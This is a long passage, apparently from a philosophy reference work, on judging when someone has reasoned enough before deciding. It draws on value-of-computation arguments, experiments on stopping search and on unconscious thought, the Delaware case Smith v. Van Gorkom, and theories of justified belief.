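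Given a cost for each step of thought and a prior, meaning the probabilities she starts with, Nora can use the value of computation to calculate exactly when to stop, and a friend who accepted the same numbers could check the result. Pollock's "respectable amount" standard allows neither, though the calculated stopping point is only as reliable as the numbers used to find it.

In the bus map example, let p be the chance that flat B is worth 12. As long as p is below three quarters, studying the map improves Nora's expected result by 2p. If studying it also takes 0.5 off her result, she should do it only when p is above one quarter. If Nora thinks p is 0.3 and her sister thinks it is 0.2, Nora should study the map and her sister should not, even though they agree about everything else.

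It is also unclear what such a probability means when the answer follows from what the agent already knows. The bus map settles whether Nora would have to change, so assigning that a probability of one half raises Savage's difficulty about the remote digit of π. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way round this that Good proposed in 1983. Nora can imagine an accomplice who has worked out the answer but hasn't told her, and she can then consistently be unsure what the accomplice knows. The encyclopedia notes that her uncertainty is then about a guessing game rather than the fact itself.

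The trick helps only with a question she has already asked, so it could not have helped with the timetable on the evening before her interview. She could have used a cruder estimate. If another ten minutes of thought had caught a mistake on one in twenty such evenings, and each mistake would have cost her 40, the ten minutes would have been worth 2. She would not have had to list what she might think of, but she would have needed a record of similar evenings and had to decide which ones counted as similar.

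The cost is also hard to determine. Icard treats it as an opportunity cost, the value of what the agent would otherwise have done with the same time, energy or memory. To work out the cost of an hour of thought, Nora would have to know what she would do with the hour instead and how much that was worth. A critic free to choose this cost could justify almost any stopping point by saying that she must have valued her sleep very highly that night. Icard describes a safeguard from research on human thinking, where theorists usually measure something simple, such as the number of steps, and convert it into a cost at the same rate for every program they compare. If an hour's sleep was worth 3 to Nora when she chose the flat, she needs a reason to value it at 30 when she plans her journey.

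Small errors in these numbers do little harm. If studying the map is worth 1 and the time it takes is worth 0.9, Nora loses only 0.1 by leaving it in the drawer. When the two values are close, it hardly matters whether she stops, so a critic has little to object to in these cases, which are the hardest to judge. Large errors cause the serious losses. At ten o'clock on the evening before her interview, Nora might have estimated the value of more thought at near zero, even though one more minute would have reminded her that her timetable was out of date.

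## Experiments on when people stop thinking

Nora had to guess what another minute of thought was worth. An experimenter can design a task with known payoffs, and sometimes a known price for each further observation. The experimenter can then calculate when a person should stop and compare that with when people do stop.

### Planning with a mouse

Thinking can't be observed directly, so some psychologists have people plan by clicking. The review *Naturalistic reinforcement learning* describes a study in which people's planning broadly matched an optimal model that balances reward against the effort of computing.

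In the study's first experiment, 95 people steered a cartoon spider across a web. Each of 16 circles hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, with all four values equally likely, and the spider's route passed through three circles. Before moving, players could click on circles to see their values, starting next to the spider and working outwards. They had to wait three seconds after each click and could stop clicking whenever they liked. Over 25 rounds, they earned a cent for every two points.

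A click stands for a step of thought, such as "what would happen if I went there?", and the wait stands for the effort of taking it. For any deduction per click, the researchers could calculate the policy with the highest expected winnings after subtracting the deductions. By varying the deduction, they found the highest possible average winnings for a given average number of clicks. The players came within 0.92 points a round of that maximum and won 4.94 points more than they would have by clicking at random.

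The best policy was more likely to stop when it had found a good route, as Simon's aspiration level would suggest. But its decision depended more on how far that route was ahead of the next best. Suppose a player has found a route worth 15 and has seen two of the three circles on a rival route, which add up to 10. She would gain from switching only if the third circle holds +10, which would make the rival worth 20. Clicking to reveal that circle is therefore worth ¼ × 5 = 1.25 points. If the two circles add up to −5 instead, the click is worth nothing, because the rival can't reach 15 whatever the third circle holds. With an aspiration level of 15, she would stop in both cases, regardless of what the click is worth.

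The players also considered the lead, but gave it too little weight. With both factors on a common scale, the lead counted nearly five times as much as the route's own value in the best policy, but only about twice as much in the players' decisions.

In later experiments, the researchers changed where the large gains and losses could be. When these were all at the far end of each path, people followed one path to its end before trying another. When they were all at the start, people compared the first steps. Both strategies are close to the best policy for those conditions. In another experiment, players could click on any circle in any order. When the largest gains and losses were at the far end, they tended to look there first, as they would under the best policy. When large values could be anywhere, they mostly still worked forwards from the spider. In that case, 92 per cent of the time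 they clicked on a circle whose predecessor they had already seen, compared with 76 per cent under the best policy, though this hardly affected their winnings. The one-step rule from the previous section generally did badly here at winning points and predicting what people would do.

These results do not show that the players calculated the best policy. In the first experiment, that policy was the best description of 45 players, but a simple habit of looking further along the most promising route best described another 41. Players who follow this habit win almost as much in that task as they would with the best policy, so their choices would look nearly optimal.

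The study also scored how well people used their clicks rather than whether they made the right number. A player who clicks twice a round and one who clicks ten times can both win the maximum for their number of clicks. We could call the first player hasty only if we knew how much she minded waiting, and the researchers could only infer that from her clicking. In the example above, 1.25 points is worth about 0.6 cents. Earning that in three seconds is equivalent to $7.50 an hour, so a player who valued her time at more than that would be right to stop.

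A click is also not quite the same as a thought. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* acknowledges that clicks are an indirect measure and that having to click may disturb the way people normally decide. In the spider game, players didn't have to remember what they had seen, they had practised with immediate feedback, and no click could show that an earlier one had misled them. After 16 clicks there was nothing left to find out. Such a game has no equivalent of Nora's discovery about her timetable. Larger problems may also call for different methods, and according to *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, it is still unclear how people solve problems too complex to search exhaustively.

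### Stopping a search too soon, and too late

The secretary problem gives a firmer standard for the amount of search, because the best stopping point follows from the rules. In *Sequential Decision Making with Relative Ranks*, Seale and Rapoport (1997) tested people on this problem in the laboratory, telling them only how each candidate ranked among those seen so far and updating the ranks after every new one. People tended to stop too soon, and later experimenters have often found the same.

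People may stop early because they find searching boring or otherwise unpleasant, which the experimenter did not account for. Even a mild dislike would be enough. With 20 flats and a prize only for choosing the best, rejecting the first four instead of the ideal seven lowers the chance of winning from 38 to 34 per cent but shortens the average search from nearly 15 viewings to 11. If each viewing is as unwelcome as losing 2 per cent of the prize, rejecting the first four is the best policy. A person who stops early may therefore be making no mistake, and even if she is, she loses little.

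We can test this explanation by charging people openly for each option they look at. In *Consumer Search*, Zwick, Rapoport and colleagues (2001) had 97 business students in Hong Kong search for a flat in a computer simulation. The students saw only the flats' ranks and tried to get the best one on the list. They could return to a flat they had passed over, but it was more likely to be gone the longer they waited. Some students had a long list and others a short one, and within each group some paid a fixed amount per visit and others paid nothing.

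When visits are free, the best policy is to see a certain number of flats and then try to rent the best so far, even if that means going back to it. If that flat is gone, the searcher should keep looking until she finds one better than all the earlier ones. When visits cost money, she should try to rent sooner, and Zwick and colleagues used simulation to work out how much sooner.

Most students who paid nothing to search searched too little, and most who paid searched too much. *Consumer Sequential Search*, the published version of the study, adds that students did search less when it cost more, but the change was too small.

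Zwick and colleagues propose that people react to patterns in the sequence of flats, which a rational searcher would ignore. Boredom alone would have made the students who paid for visits stop earlier than the calculated point, but they stopped later. Enjoyment of searching would explain why they went on too long but not why the others stopped too soon. Misjudgement may also play a part. In other experiments, where people earned more for choosing better applicants, they again stopped too early. They overestimated how good the early applicants were and gave too little thought to those they had yet to see.

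Because the experimenters set the list of flats, the prize and the price of each visit, they could say that a student had stopped three flats too late. As Zwick and colleagues point out, search can be called "too much" only in comparison with a best policy. Outside the laboratory, researchers often don't know what a visit costs the searcher or what she believes about the market, and if they get either wrong, they can mistake a sensible search for a foolish one.

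The study also shows why we can't take what most people do as the standard for what they should do. Most of the students who paid for their visits made more visits than were worth paying for.

Pollock, who took norms to describe competence, could call these mistakes performance errors. He would then want some sign that people know better than they act, such as improvement with practice. The evidence for such improvement is mixed. Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues report in *Learning To Stop Searching* that Seale and Rapoport found no evidence of learning. Other experimenters found none even when they offered detailed feedback and money. But in Goldstein and colleagues' own experiment, thousands of people played repeatedly and quickly moved towards the best policy.

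One difference is that Goldstein and colleagues showed players the actual value of each option. An earlier version of their paper, *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem* (2017), explains that people who see only ranks can't learn how the values are spread. So the players may have learned what counts as a high value in one game, rather than when to stop in general. Someone who has rented ten flats in one city can recognize a good one, but this may not help her judge how long to think about a job offer.

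### Thinking about the reasons

Continuing the search for a flat could do harm because a flat the searcher had passed over might be gone. Some psychologists have argued that more thought can make a choice worse even when every option is still available.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of experts. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, each student tasted five jams. Before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The ratings of the students who wrote about their major had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship), compared with 0.11 for those who wrote about the jams.

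In a second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who look for reasons may settle on poor criteria and choose by them. For example, someone might find it easy to write that a jam is lumpy, and then give lumpiness more weight than she did when she was just tasting. People who evaluate many attributes may have a different problem, because their ratings of the options become more alike.

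Neither experiment shows that people should have stopped thinking earlier. In the jam experiment, both groups spent time writing, but about different things. Nora could spend an hour on the bus timetable without asking herself why she likes a flat.

The MIT Press Reader, which publishes excerpts from books, raises further doubts about the jam experiment. Tastes are hard to put into words, and most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have muddled or forgotten some. In an early version, five students explained each jam straight after tasting it, and they agreed better with the experts. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that the delay may partly explain why the other students agreed less with the experts.

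Agreement with experts is also a doubtful standard for judging what a student chooses to eat for breakfast. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that a changed attitude doesn't show that reflection does harm, since the new attitude might be better informed. They still think reflection can do harm, because people often form good enough preferences on their own. This claim applies only to some choices, so it doesn't set a general limit on how much to think.

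### Choosing a car while doing a puzzle

The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis proposed that people handle complicated choices better if they think about something else for a while, because unconscious thought can take in more information than conscious thought. If he were right, Nora might do best to read about her flats and then do a crossword before choosing.

In his experiments, people read about a dozen features of each of several cars, one feature at a time. Some then thought about the cars for a few minutes while others worked on puzzles. In an experiment published in 2006, 60 per cent of those who did puzzles picked the best car, compared with 25 per cent of those who thought about the cars, which is the rate expected from guessing among four cars. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, list only 20 people in each group, so 12 people picked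 the best car after doing puzzles and 5 did after thinking.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, Acker tested 98 Australian students, pooled the results of 17 experiments and found little evidence for the effect. Supporters of the theory replied with a larger analysis. They found a small average benefit and concluded that it appears only under certain conditions, such as when people see pictures as well as words. In *The unconscious thought advantage*, Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012) looked for the effect under such conditions and did not find it, but they also used small groups.

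Nieuwenstein and colleagues then ran the experiment with 399 psychology students in Amsterdam, using the conditions the supporters had listed as favourable. The students chose among four cars and among four flats. In each set, the best option had nine desirable features out of twelve, two had six and the worst had three. Each student made one choice after deliberating and the other after three minutes of word puzzles. Half the students had to deliberate for three minutes, and the rest could take as long as they liked.

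| What the students did before choosing | Chose the best option |
|---|---|
| Word puzzles for three minutes | 61.9% |
| Deliberated (both groups together) | 58.2% |
| Deliberated for three minutes | 59.4% |
| Deliberated for as long as they liked | 56.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Nieuwenstein and colleagues also compared the hypothesis that distraction makes no difference with the hypothesis that it helps about as much as it did in six experiments by the theory's supporters. The results were 7.83 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now give the second a chance of about 11 per cent. This is evidence against a large benefit, since distracted people in those six experiments did twice as well as the others, but it is weaker evidence against a small one.

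Their pooled analysis of 61 results weakens the case for even a small benefit from distraction. Forty-five results were not significant, 12 favoured distraction and 4 favoured deliberation. The average benefit of distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, but the results that favoured it came from small studies. Small studies with the opposite result seemed to be missing, probably because they are harder to publish. Correcting for this reduced the average to 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero.

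*A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) describes similarly inconsistent results on whether doctors diagnose better after a distraction. The advice to leave a hard choice to the unconscious therefore has little support. But the students in Amsterdam did no better after deliberating than after doing puzzles, so their results don't support longer deliberation either.

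The students who could choose how long to deliberate took 23 seconds on average. They did about as well as those who had to wait three minutes, and the students who took longer were no more likely to choose correctly. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds while reading about the options. The descriptions took two minutes to appear, and the researchers started timing only after that, so the 23 seconds excludes any thinking the students did while reading. Nora likewise does much of her thinking while she walks round the flats and reads the leases, so the time she spends at her kitchen table afterwards is a poor measure of how much she has thought.

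## A board's two-hour decision: judging whether someone reasoned enough

The researchers in Amsterdam couldn't tell from a clock how much their students had thought. The Supreme Court of Delaware faced a similar problem in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), where it had to decide whether a company's directors had thought enough before they agreed to sell it. Shareholders were asking for more than $100 million. The judges were applying company law and did not discuss Pollock, so the comparison with his standard is this reference's own. The case is useful for that comparison because the court had to assess the directors' deliberation separately from how the sale turned out.

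### The sale of Trans Union

Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* reprints the opinion. Trans Union leased railway cars and had more tax credits than it could use. In September 1980 its finance chief, Donald Romans, roughly estimated what a buyer could pay by borrowing most of the price and repaying the loans from Trans Union's earnings. He found that this would be very easy at $50 a share and very difficult at $60. The shares were trading at about $37. The chairman, Jerome Van Gorkom, settled on $55 and proposed it to the investor Jay Pritzker without consulting the board.

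Pritzker agreed and demanded an answer by the evening of Sunday 21 September. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on Saturday without announcing its purpose. An hour beforehand he told his senior managers, and nearly all of them opposed the sale. Nine of the ten directors attended. Van Gorkom described the offer for twenty minutes, but he did not mention that he had suggested the price himself or how he had arrived at it. Romans told the directors that $55 was at the beginning of the fair price range. Nobody in the room had a written summary, and neither Van Gorkom nor any other director had read the agreement. After about two hours the directors approved it, and Van Gorkom signed it that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago opera.

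Delaware judges begin with the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in what they honestly believed to be the company's interests. To rebut it here, the shareholders had to show that the directors had been grossly negligent in informing themselves. The directors were supposed to gather "all material information reasonably available to them", which is much less than warrant would require. Gross negligence is also a lenient test, so a board might pass it with less than a respectable amount of reasoning.

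The trial judge ruled for the directors, and the Supreme Court reversed by three votes to two. The majority found that the directors had not learned of Van Gorkom's part in setting the price, did not know what the company was worth, and had approved the sale in two hours without prior notice or an emergency. No director had asked Romans why he put $55 at the bottom of his range, or whether his department could value the company in the 36 hours left before the deadline. The majority presumed that, if asked, he would have told them his figures were rough and showed only what a buyer could finance.

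In Pollock's terms, that answer would have been an undercutting defeater for the inference from Romans's range to a fair price. The directors already knew enough to find another. They relied on the $55 price being 48 per cent above the market price, but they also knew that the market had consistently undervalued the company. Like Nora with her timetable, they had not put the two facts together.

Justice McNeilly, dissenting, accepted the majority's statement of the law but not its conclusion. The five directors who worked for Trans Union had a combined 116 years at the company, and the outside directors had a combined 78 years as chief executives. The board had reviewed a five-year forecast in July and a consultants' study, which had taken 18 months, in August. He thought these directors were well able to make an informed judgment on the spot. The majority replied that nobody had mentioned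 the forecast or the study at the meeting, and that neither document contained a valuation of the company. Justice Christie also dissented, briefly, because he thought the record as a whole supported the directors.

Mitchell (2023), in *Proceduralism*, counts the decision as the first of three in eighteen months that weakened the business judgment rule. The Delaware legislature responded in 1986 by letting companies adopt a clause that frees directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Such clauses are now standard. According to Open Casebook, a Delaware court probably wouldn't make directors pay on the same facts today, even without such a clause.

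### Six tests of a respectable amount

The arguments in the case suggest six tests an outsider might use to judge whether someone reasoned enough. The first two in the table, time and proportion, fit if Pollock's standard concerns the quantity of reasoning. The next three fit if it concerns quality, and the last fits if it concerns procedure.

| Test | The directors on 20 September | What an outsider can check |
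|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Two hours | The length of a meeting, but not thinking done elsewhere |
| Options and main consequences covered | Nobody raised the tax consequences for shareholders | What the minutes and papers mention |
| Obvious defeaters checked | Nobody asked where the $55 came from | Which questions people asked, if someone kept a record |
| Stability under recent thought | They approved the sale again in October and January | Later votes, but seldom private doubts |
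| Proportion to the stakes and the time available | Two hours for a $690 million sale, with 36 hours left | The stakes and the deadline, but not the right proportion |
| A procedure with a good record | They relied on their chairman | Whether they followed it, and its results if anyone recorded them |

Time spent deliberating is the easiest measure to check and the least informative. Van Gorkom would pass a test based on time because he had been considering a sale for weeks, but there is no good evidence that he ever addressed the main question, which was what the company was worth. A doctor who has seen a rash a thousand times, on the other hand, may need only a few seconds to recognise it.

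A board could compare six possible buyers and look into taxes, jobs and pensions, but base every comparison on one valuation that nobody had checked. It would have considered its options and their consequences without having reasoned enough. An outsider judging whether a board reasoned enough also has to know what its options were. When the directors reconsidered the sale in January, their lawyers told them that they could recommend it to shareholders, recommend against it or stay neutral. The court's majority held that the law didn't allow them to recommend against it or stay neutral, and that they had overlooked the real alternative, cancelling the agreement.

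The test of obvious defeaters comes closest to the majority's reasoning, and it seems the most useful of the six. But a person can check every obvious objection to one plan without ever looking for a better one. Nora might confirm that the 8.05 still runs and is seldom late, but fail to notice that her interview invitation offers a video call instead.

A conclusion can remain stable because no one examines it further. The directors voted for the sale three times, but in October they approved changes to the agreement without seeing them, and by January they could not withdraw without risking a lawsuit from Pritzker. Stability is also not always necessary, since the man in Damascus may reasonably stop deliberating while his conclusion is still going back and forth.

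Morton illustrates proportion with two chemical tests. A teacher checking the purity of magnesium for a classroom demonstration wants an answer within half an hour, because she can always do a different demonstration. Someone checking an ingredient for a vaccine will accept a procedure that takes a week. By this test the directors did badly. Trans Union had about 12.5 million shares, so if an hour of questions had had just one chance in a hundred of leading to an extra dollar a share, it would have been worth about $125,000 to the shareholders. (The one in a hundred is invented.)

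However, an agent can cause her own shortage of time. Suppose Nora has a week to read a lease, opens it ten minutes before she has to sign, and reads carefully for all ten. Her effort is proportionate to the time she has left, but she should have started sooner. An assessor therefore has to ask where the deadline came from. Pritzker had set Trans Union's deadline, and no director suggested asking him to extend it.

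A procedure with a good record can fail if the agent follows it only superficially. For example, a board could commission a valuation from a reliable bank and never read it. It is also unclear which procedure an agent has followed. Trans Union's directors could say that they had relied on a man who had been chief executive for seventeen years, and that doing so had usually worked well. A critic could describe the same conduct as approving an unread contract after a twenty-minute speech, which probably has a worse record.

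In *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, Hughes discusses this difficulty, known as the generality problem, as an objection to judging beliefs by the reliability of the methods people use to form them. He replies that we can tell whether someone formed a belief reliably without a principled way of classifying methods. That is plausible for a guess or a careful proof, but here the two descriptions lead to opposite verdicts.

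### Hindsight, missing records and ability

The majority insisted on judging the directors only by what they could reasonably have known on 20 September. This is hard for anyone who knows that in December the investment firm KKR offered $60 a share and withdrew the offer within hours. To that person, it will seem obvious that the directors should have asked whether the company was worth more than $55. McNeilly also looked at later events but drew the opposite lesson, because a bank had approached some 150 companies and none had made a firm offer better than Pritzker's. An assessor can guard against hindsight by imagining that KKR never appeared. If she would then excuse the directors, she is judging them by the result.

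In 2006 the same court found that Disney's directors had taken due care in making a decision that turned out badly. Disney had hired Michael Ovitz as its president, dismissed him after fourteen months and paid him about $130 million. Before the hiring, two directors and a pay consultant had met to calculate the value of his contract under various assumptions. Trans Union's directors had lost their case even though they obtained a price well above the market price. Open Casebook asks whether the two boards really deliberated so differently, or whether the judges described the Disney board's deliberations more favourably.

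Assessors also cannot see most of what people think. The majority wanted "credible contemporary evidence" that Trans Union's directors had known what they were doing. The directors claimed to have insisted on the right to accept a better offer, but this was not in the minutes, they never produced the original agreement, and their lawyer did not testify. A court can reasonably hold a missing record against a company, because companies can keep minutes, but Nora does not write down what occurs to her on the bus. If her friends credited only the thoughts she could document, she would have a reason to spend the evening writing instead of thinking. She could also make up her mind and write a careful justification afterwards.

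Differences in ability complicate the assessment in two ways. McNeilly was right that experienced people may need less time, but we can also fairly expect them to notice more. One of the outside directors, Graham Morgan, had been involved in 31 or 32 takeovers, so it seems fair to expect him to have asked who first proposed the price. Experience in one task may also help little with another. The directors knew how to run Trans Union, but none of them was an investment banker or a trained financial analyst. The court did not have to decide how much each director should have noticed, because they had presented a joint defence and it treated them as one.

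Finally, the assessor also has to stop deliberating, so a verdict on someone else's reasoning is at best justified by the assessor's own reasoning so far. The Supreme Court heard the case more than once and took seven months after the last hearing to decide it. One director, Thomas O'Boyle, then argued that illness had kept him away from both the September and the October meetings. His absence seems relevant to whether he had been negligent at them, but the court refused to consider the argument because he had passed up an earlier chance to make it. The court had to close the case at some point, but it did so without examining a plausible defeater. Six judges, including the trial judge, ruled on the directors' conduct, and they split three to three.

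### When the inquiry harms the child

A few more hours of questions would have done Trans Union's shareholders little harm, but a longer inquiry in a custody dispute can hurt the child it is meant to help. The philosopher and social scientist Jon Elster discussed such disputes in *Solomonic Judgments* (Elster 1987), an essay that later gave its title to a book. According to the bookseller Akademika, he leaves aside plainly unfit parents and assumes that a protracted dispute is against the child's immediate interests. He then compares a strong presumption in favour of the mother, a strong presumption in favour of the main carer, and tossing a coin. He argues that the presumptions may be preferable for some time, but that there is a case for the coin in the long term.

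Suppose one home would be 10 points better for a child than the other (the numbers here are invented), and the judge has no idea which. Six months of reports and hearings would raise his chance of choosing the better home from 50 to 60 per cent, which is worth 1 point to the child on average. If six months of conflict between her parents would do her 3 points of harm, he should toss a coin now. But suppose one parent may be violent, so that the wrong home would be 100 points worse, and a month's inquiry would raise his chance of choosing the right home from 50 to 90 per cent. The inquiry would then be worth 40 points on average and do perhaps half a point of harm, so he should carry it out.

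A judge can't always know beforehand which kind of case he has. He could begin with a short inquiry into whether either parent is unfit and toss the coin if he finds nothing. To decide how short the inquiry should be, he would need to know how often judges have found anything in such inquiries.

In *Rationality and behavior*, Elster (2015) uses "hyperrationality" for a tendency to search for the abstractly optimal decision, when discussing people who ignore the drawbacks of deliberating. A hyperrational judge could do very well on most of the six tests, because deliberating longer would add to the time he had spent, the consequences he had covered and the objections he had checked. Only the test of proportion counts against him, and only if the assessor includes the harm to the child.

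### Can a vague standard do the job?

Pollock's defenders can say that a vague standard is still usable because everyone agrees about the extremes. The test of gross negligence relies on this idea. A court only has to decide whether directors fell far short of informing themselves well enough, without finding the exact point that would have been enough. But in this case the judges disagreed about whether the directors were anywhere near that extreme. The majority found gross negligence, while McNeilly thought the same directors had taken "the utmost care".

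Clear cases also tend not to need a standard. American courts award custody according to "the best interests of the child". The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cogent Case for a New Child Custody Standard* reports that critics call this too vague to work. If one parent is clearly more suitable, the family has usually settled privately, so judges see mostly the difficult cases. Similarly, people usually ask whether they have thought enough when the answer is unclear, which is where Pollock's standard helps least.

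When Nora was choosing a flat, stopping slightly too early or too late would have made very little difference to her. It matters more to someone who faces a penalty, since one unasked question might mean owing millions instead of nothing. Vagueness can also encourage disputes. Scientific American describes the best-interests rule as so vague that nobody can predict the outcome of a custody case, which gives each parent some hope of winning in court.

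A definite rule would give more predictable results, but it may be arbitrary. *Divorce Child Custody Disputes* (1987) presents this as a dilemma for legislators and looks for rules that settle disputes automatically without being arbitrary. A comparable rule for deliberation might be to sleep on any purchase that costs more than a month's pay. Others could easily check whether someone had followed it. It would prevent some hasty mistakes but would sometimes waste a day.

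Delaware's legislature took a different approach. It kept the directors' duty to inform themselves but let companies remove the damages for breaching it. People can then use a vague standard to guide and criticise directors without ruining anyone whose conduct was borderline. This suits Pollock's purposes better than a penalty would, because he wanted to advise agents on how to think.

### Judging the inquiry or the belief

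Suppose Nora glances at the timetable on her wall, decides within seconds to take the 8.05 and goes to bed. The train still runs under the winter timetable, and she arrives on time. She stopped deliberating too early, though her conclusion was right. We could criticize her inquiry, her belief that the train would get her there, or both.

By Feldman and Conee's standard, someone who investigates lazily can still be justified in believing what her limited evidence supports. In that case, only her inquiry is at fault. Whether this describes Nora depends on what counts as her evidence. If her evidence includes the timetable change, which she knew about but had not thought of, her belief was unjustified too. Pollock would count the belief as justified, but he could still say that she chose before doing a respectable amount of reasoning.

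Hughes judges a belief by whether the person formed it in a way that reliably gets things right. In one of his examples, an ideal agent could easily prove a mathematical theorem that is far too hard for Hughes to prove. The ideal agent should believe the theorem, but Hughes should suspend judgement because he would only be guessing. On this view, Nora's belief was irrational even though it was true, because an old timetable is a poor guide just after a change. Speed matters only if it makes a person less reliable, so a stationmaster who answered equally fast from knowledge of the new timetable would have had a rational belief.

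Hughes also points out that what a person "can" reliably find out depends on which facts we hold fixed. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who could speak Finnish in the sense that he had the necessary larynx and brain, but not in the sense that he had learned it. If we hold fixed that Trans Union's directors had two hours and no documents, they could not have formed a reliable belief about the company's value and should have suspended judgement. If we hold fixed only the Sunday deadline, they might have obtained a reliable figure from Romans's department. Either way, they should not have believed on Saturday afternoon that $55 was fair. Suspending judgement would not have settled how they should vote, though, because delaying the sale was also a choice with consequences.

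Hughes rejects the view that standards for belief are mere social conventions, although the word "respectable" may suggest that a community decides how much reasoning is enough. If we extend his position to the directors, what matters is how often people who decide this way get a company's value right, whatever other boards do. Some philosophers do think convention sets the standards for limited agents, and McNeilly's dissent has something in common with their view, since he reminded his colleagues that the corporate world works on "the fast track". If custom set the standard, two hours might have been enough in a Chicago boardroom in 1980 and too little after the court's ruling.

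Morton ties belief more closely to the inquiry that produces it. In his example, someone plans to toss a coin in twenty sets of ten and to call it fair if heads and tails end up fewer than 15 apart. After nineteen sets, heads are ahead by 12. (Morton's figure is 11, but 190 tosses always leave an even difference.) If the coin is fair, the last set still has a 17 per cent chance of taking the lead past the limit. Morton thinks she should wait for that set before concluding anything, although she would have been entitled to conclude from the same 190 tosses if she had planned only nineteen sets. She may have planned twenty because she was going to bet heavily on the coin. If she stops at nineteen, she has closed the question too soon, even if she is right.

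The Delaware court assessed the directors' deliberation separately from their price. It held that they had breached their duty by informing themselves too little, then sent the case back to determine what the shares had been worth on 20 September 1980. The directors would owe the shareholders any amount by which that value exceeded $55 per share. They would still have breached their duty even if the shares had been worth $55 or less and they owed no damages.
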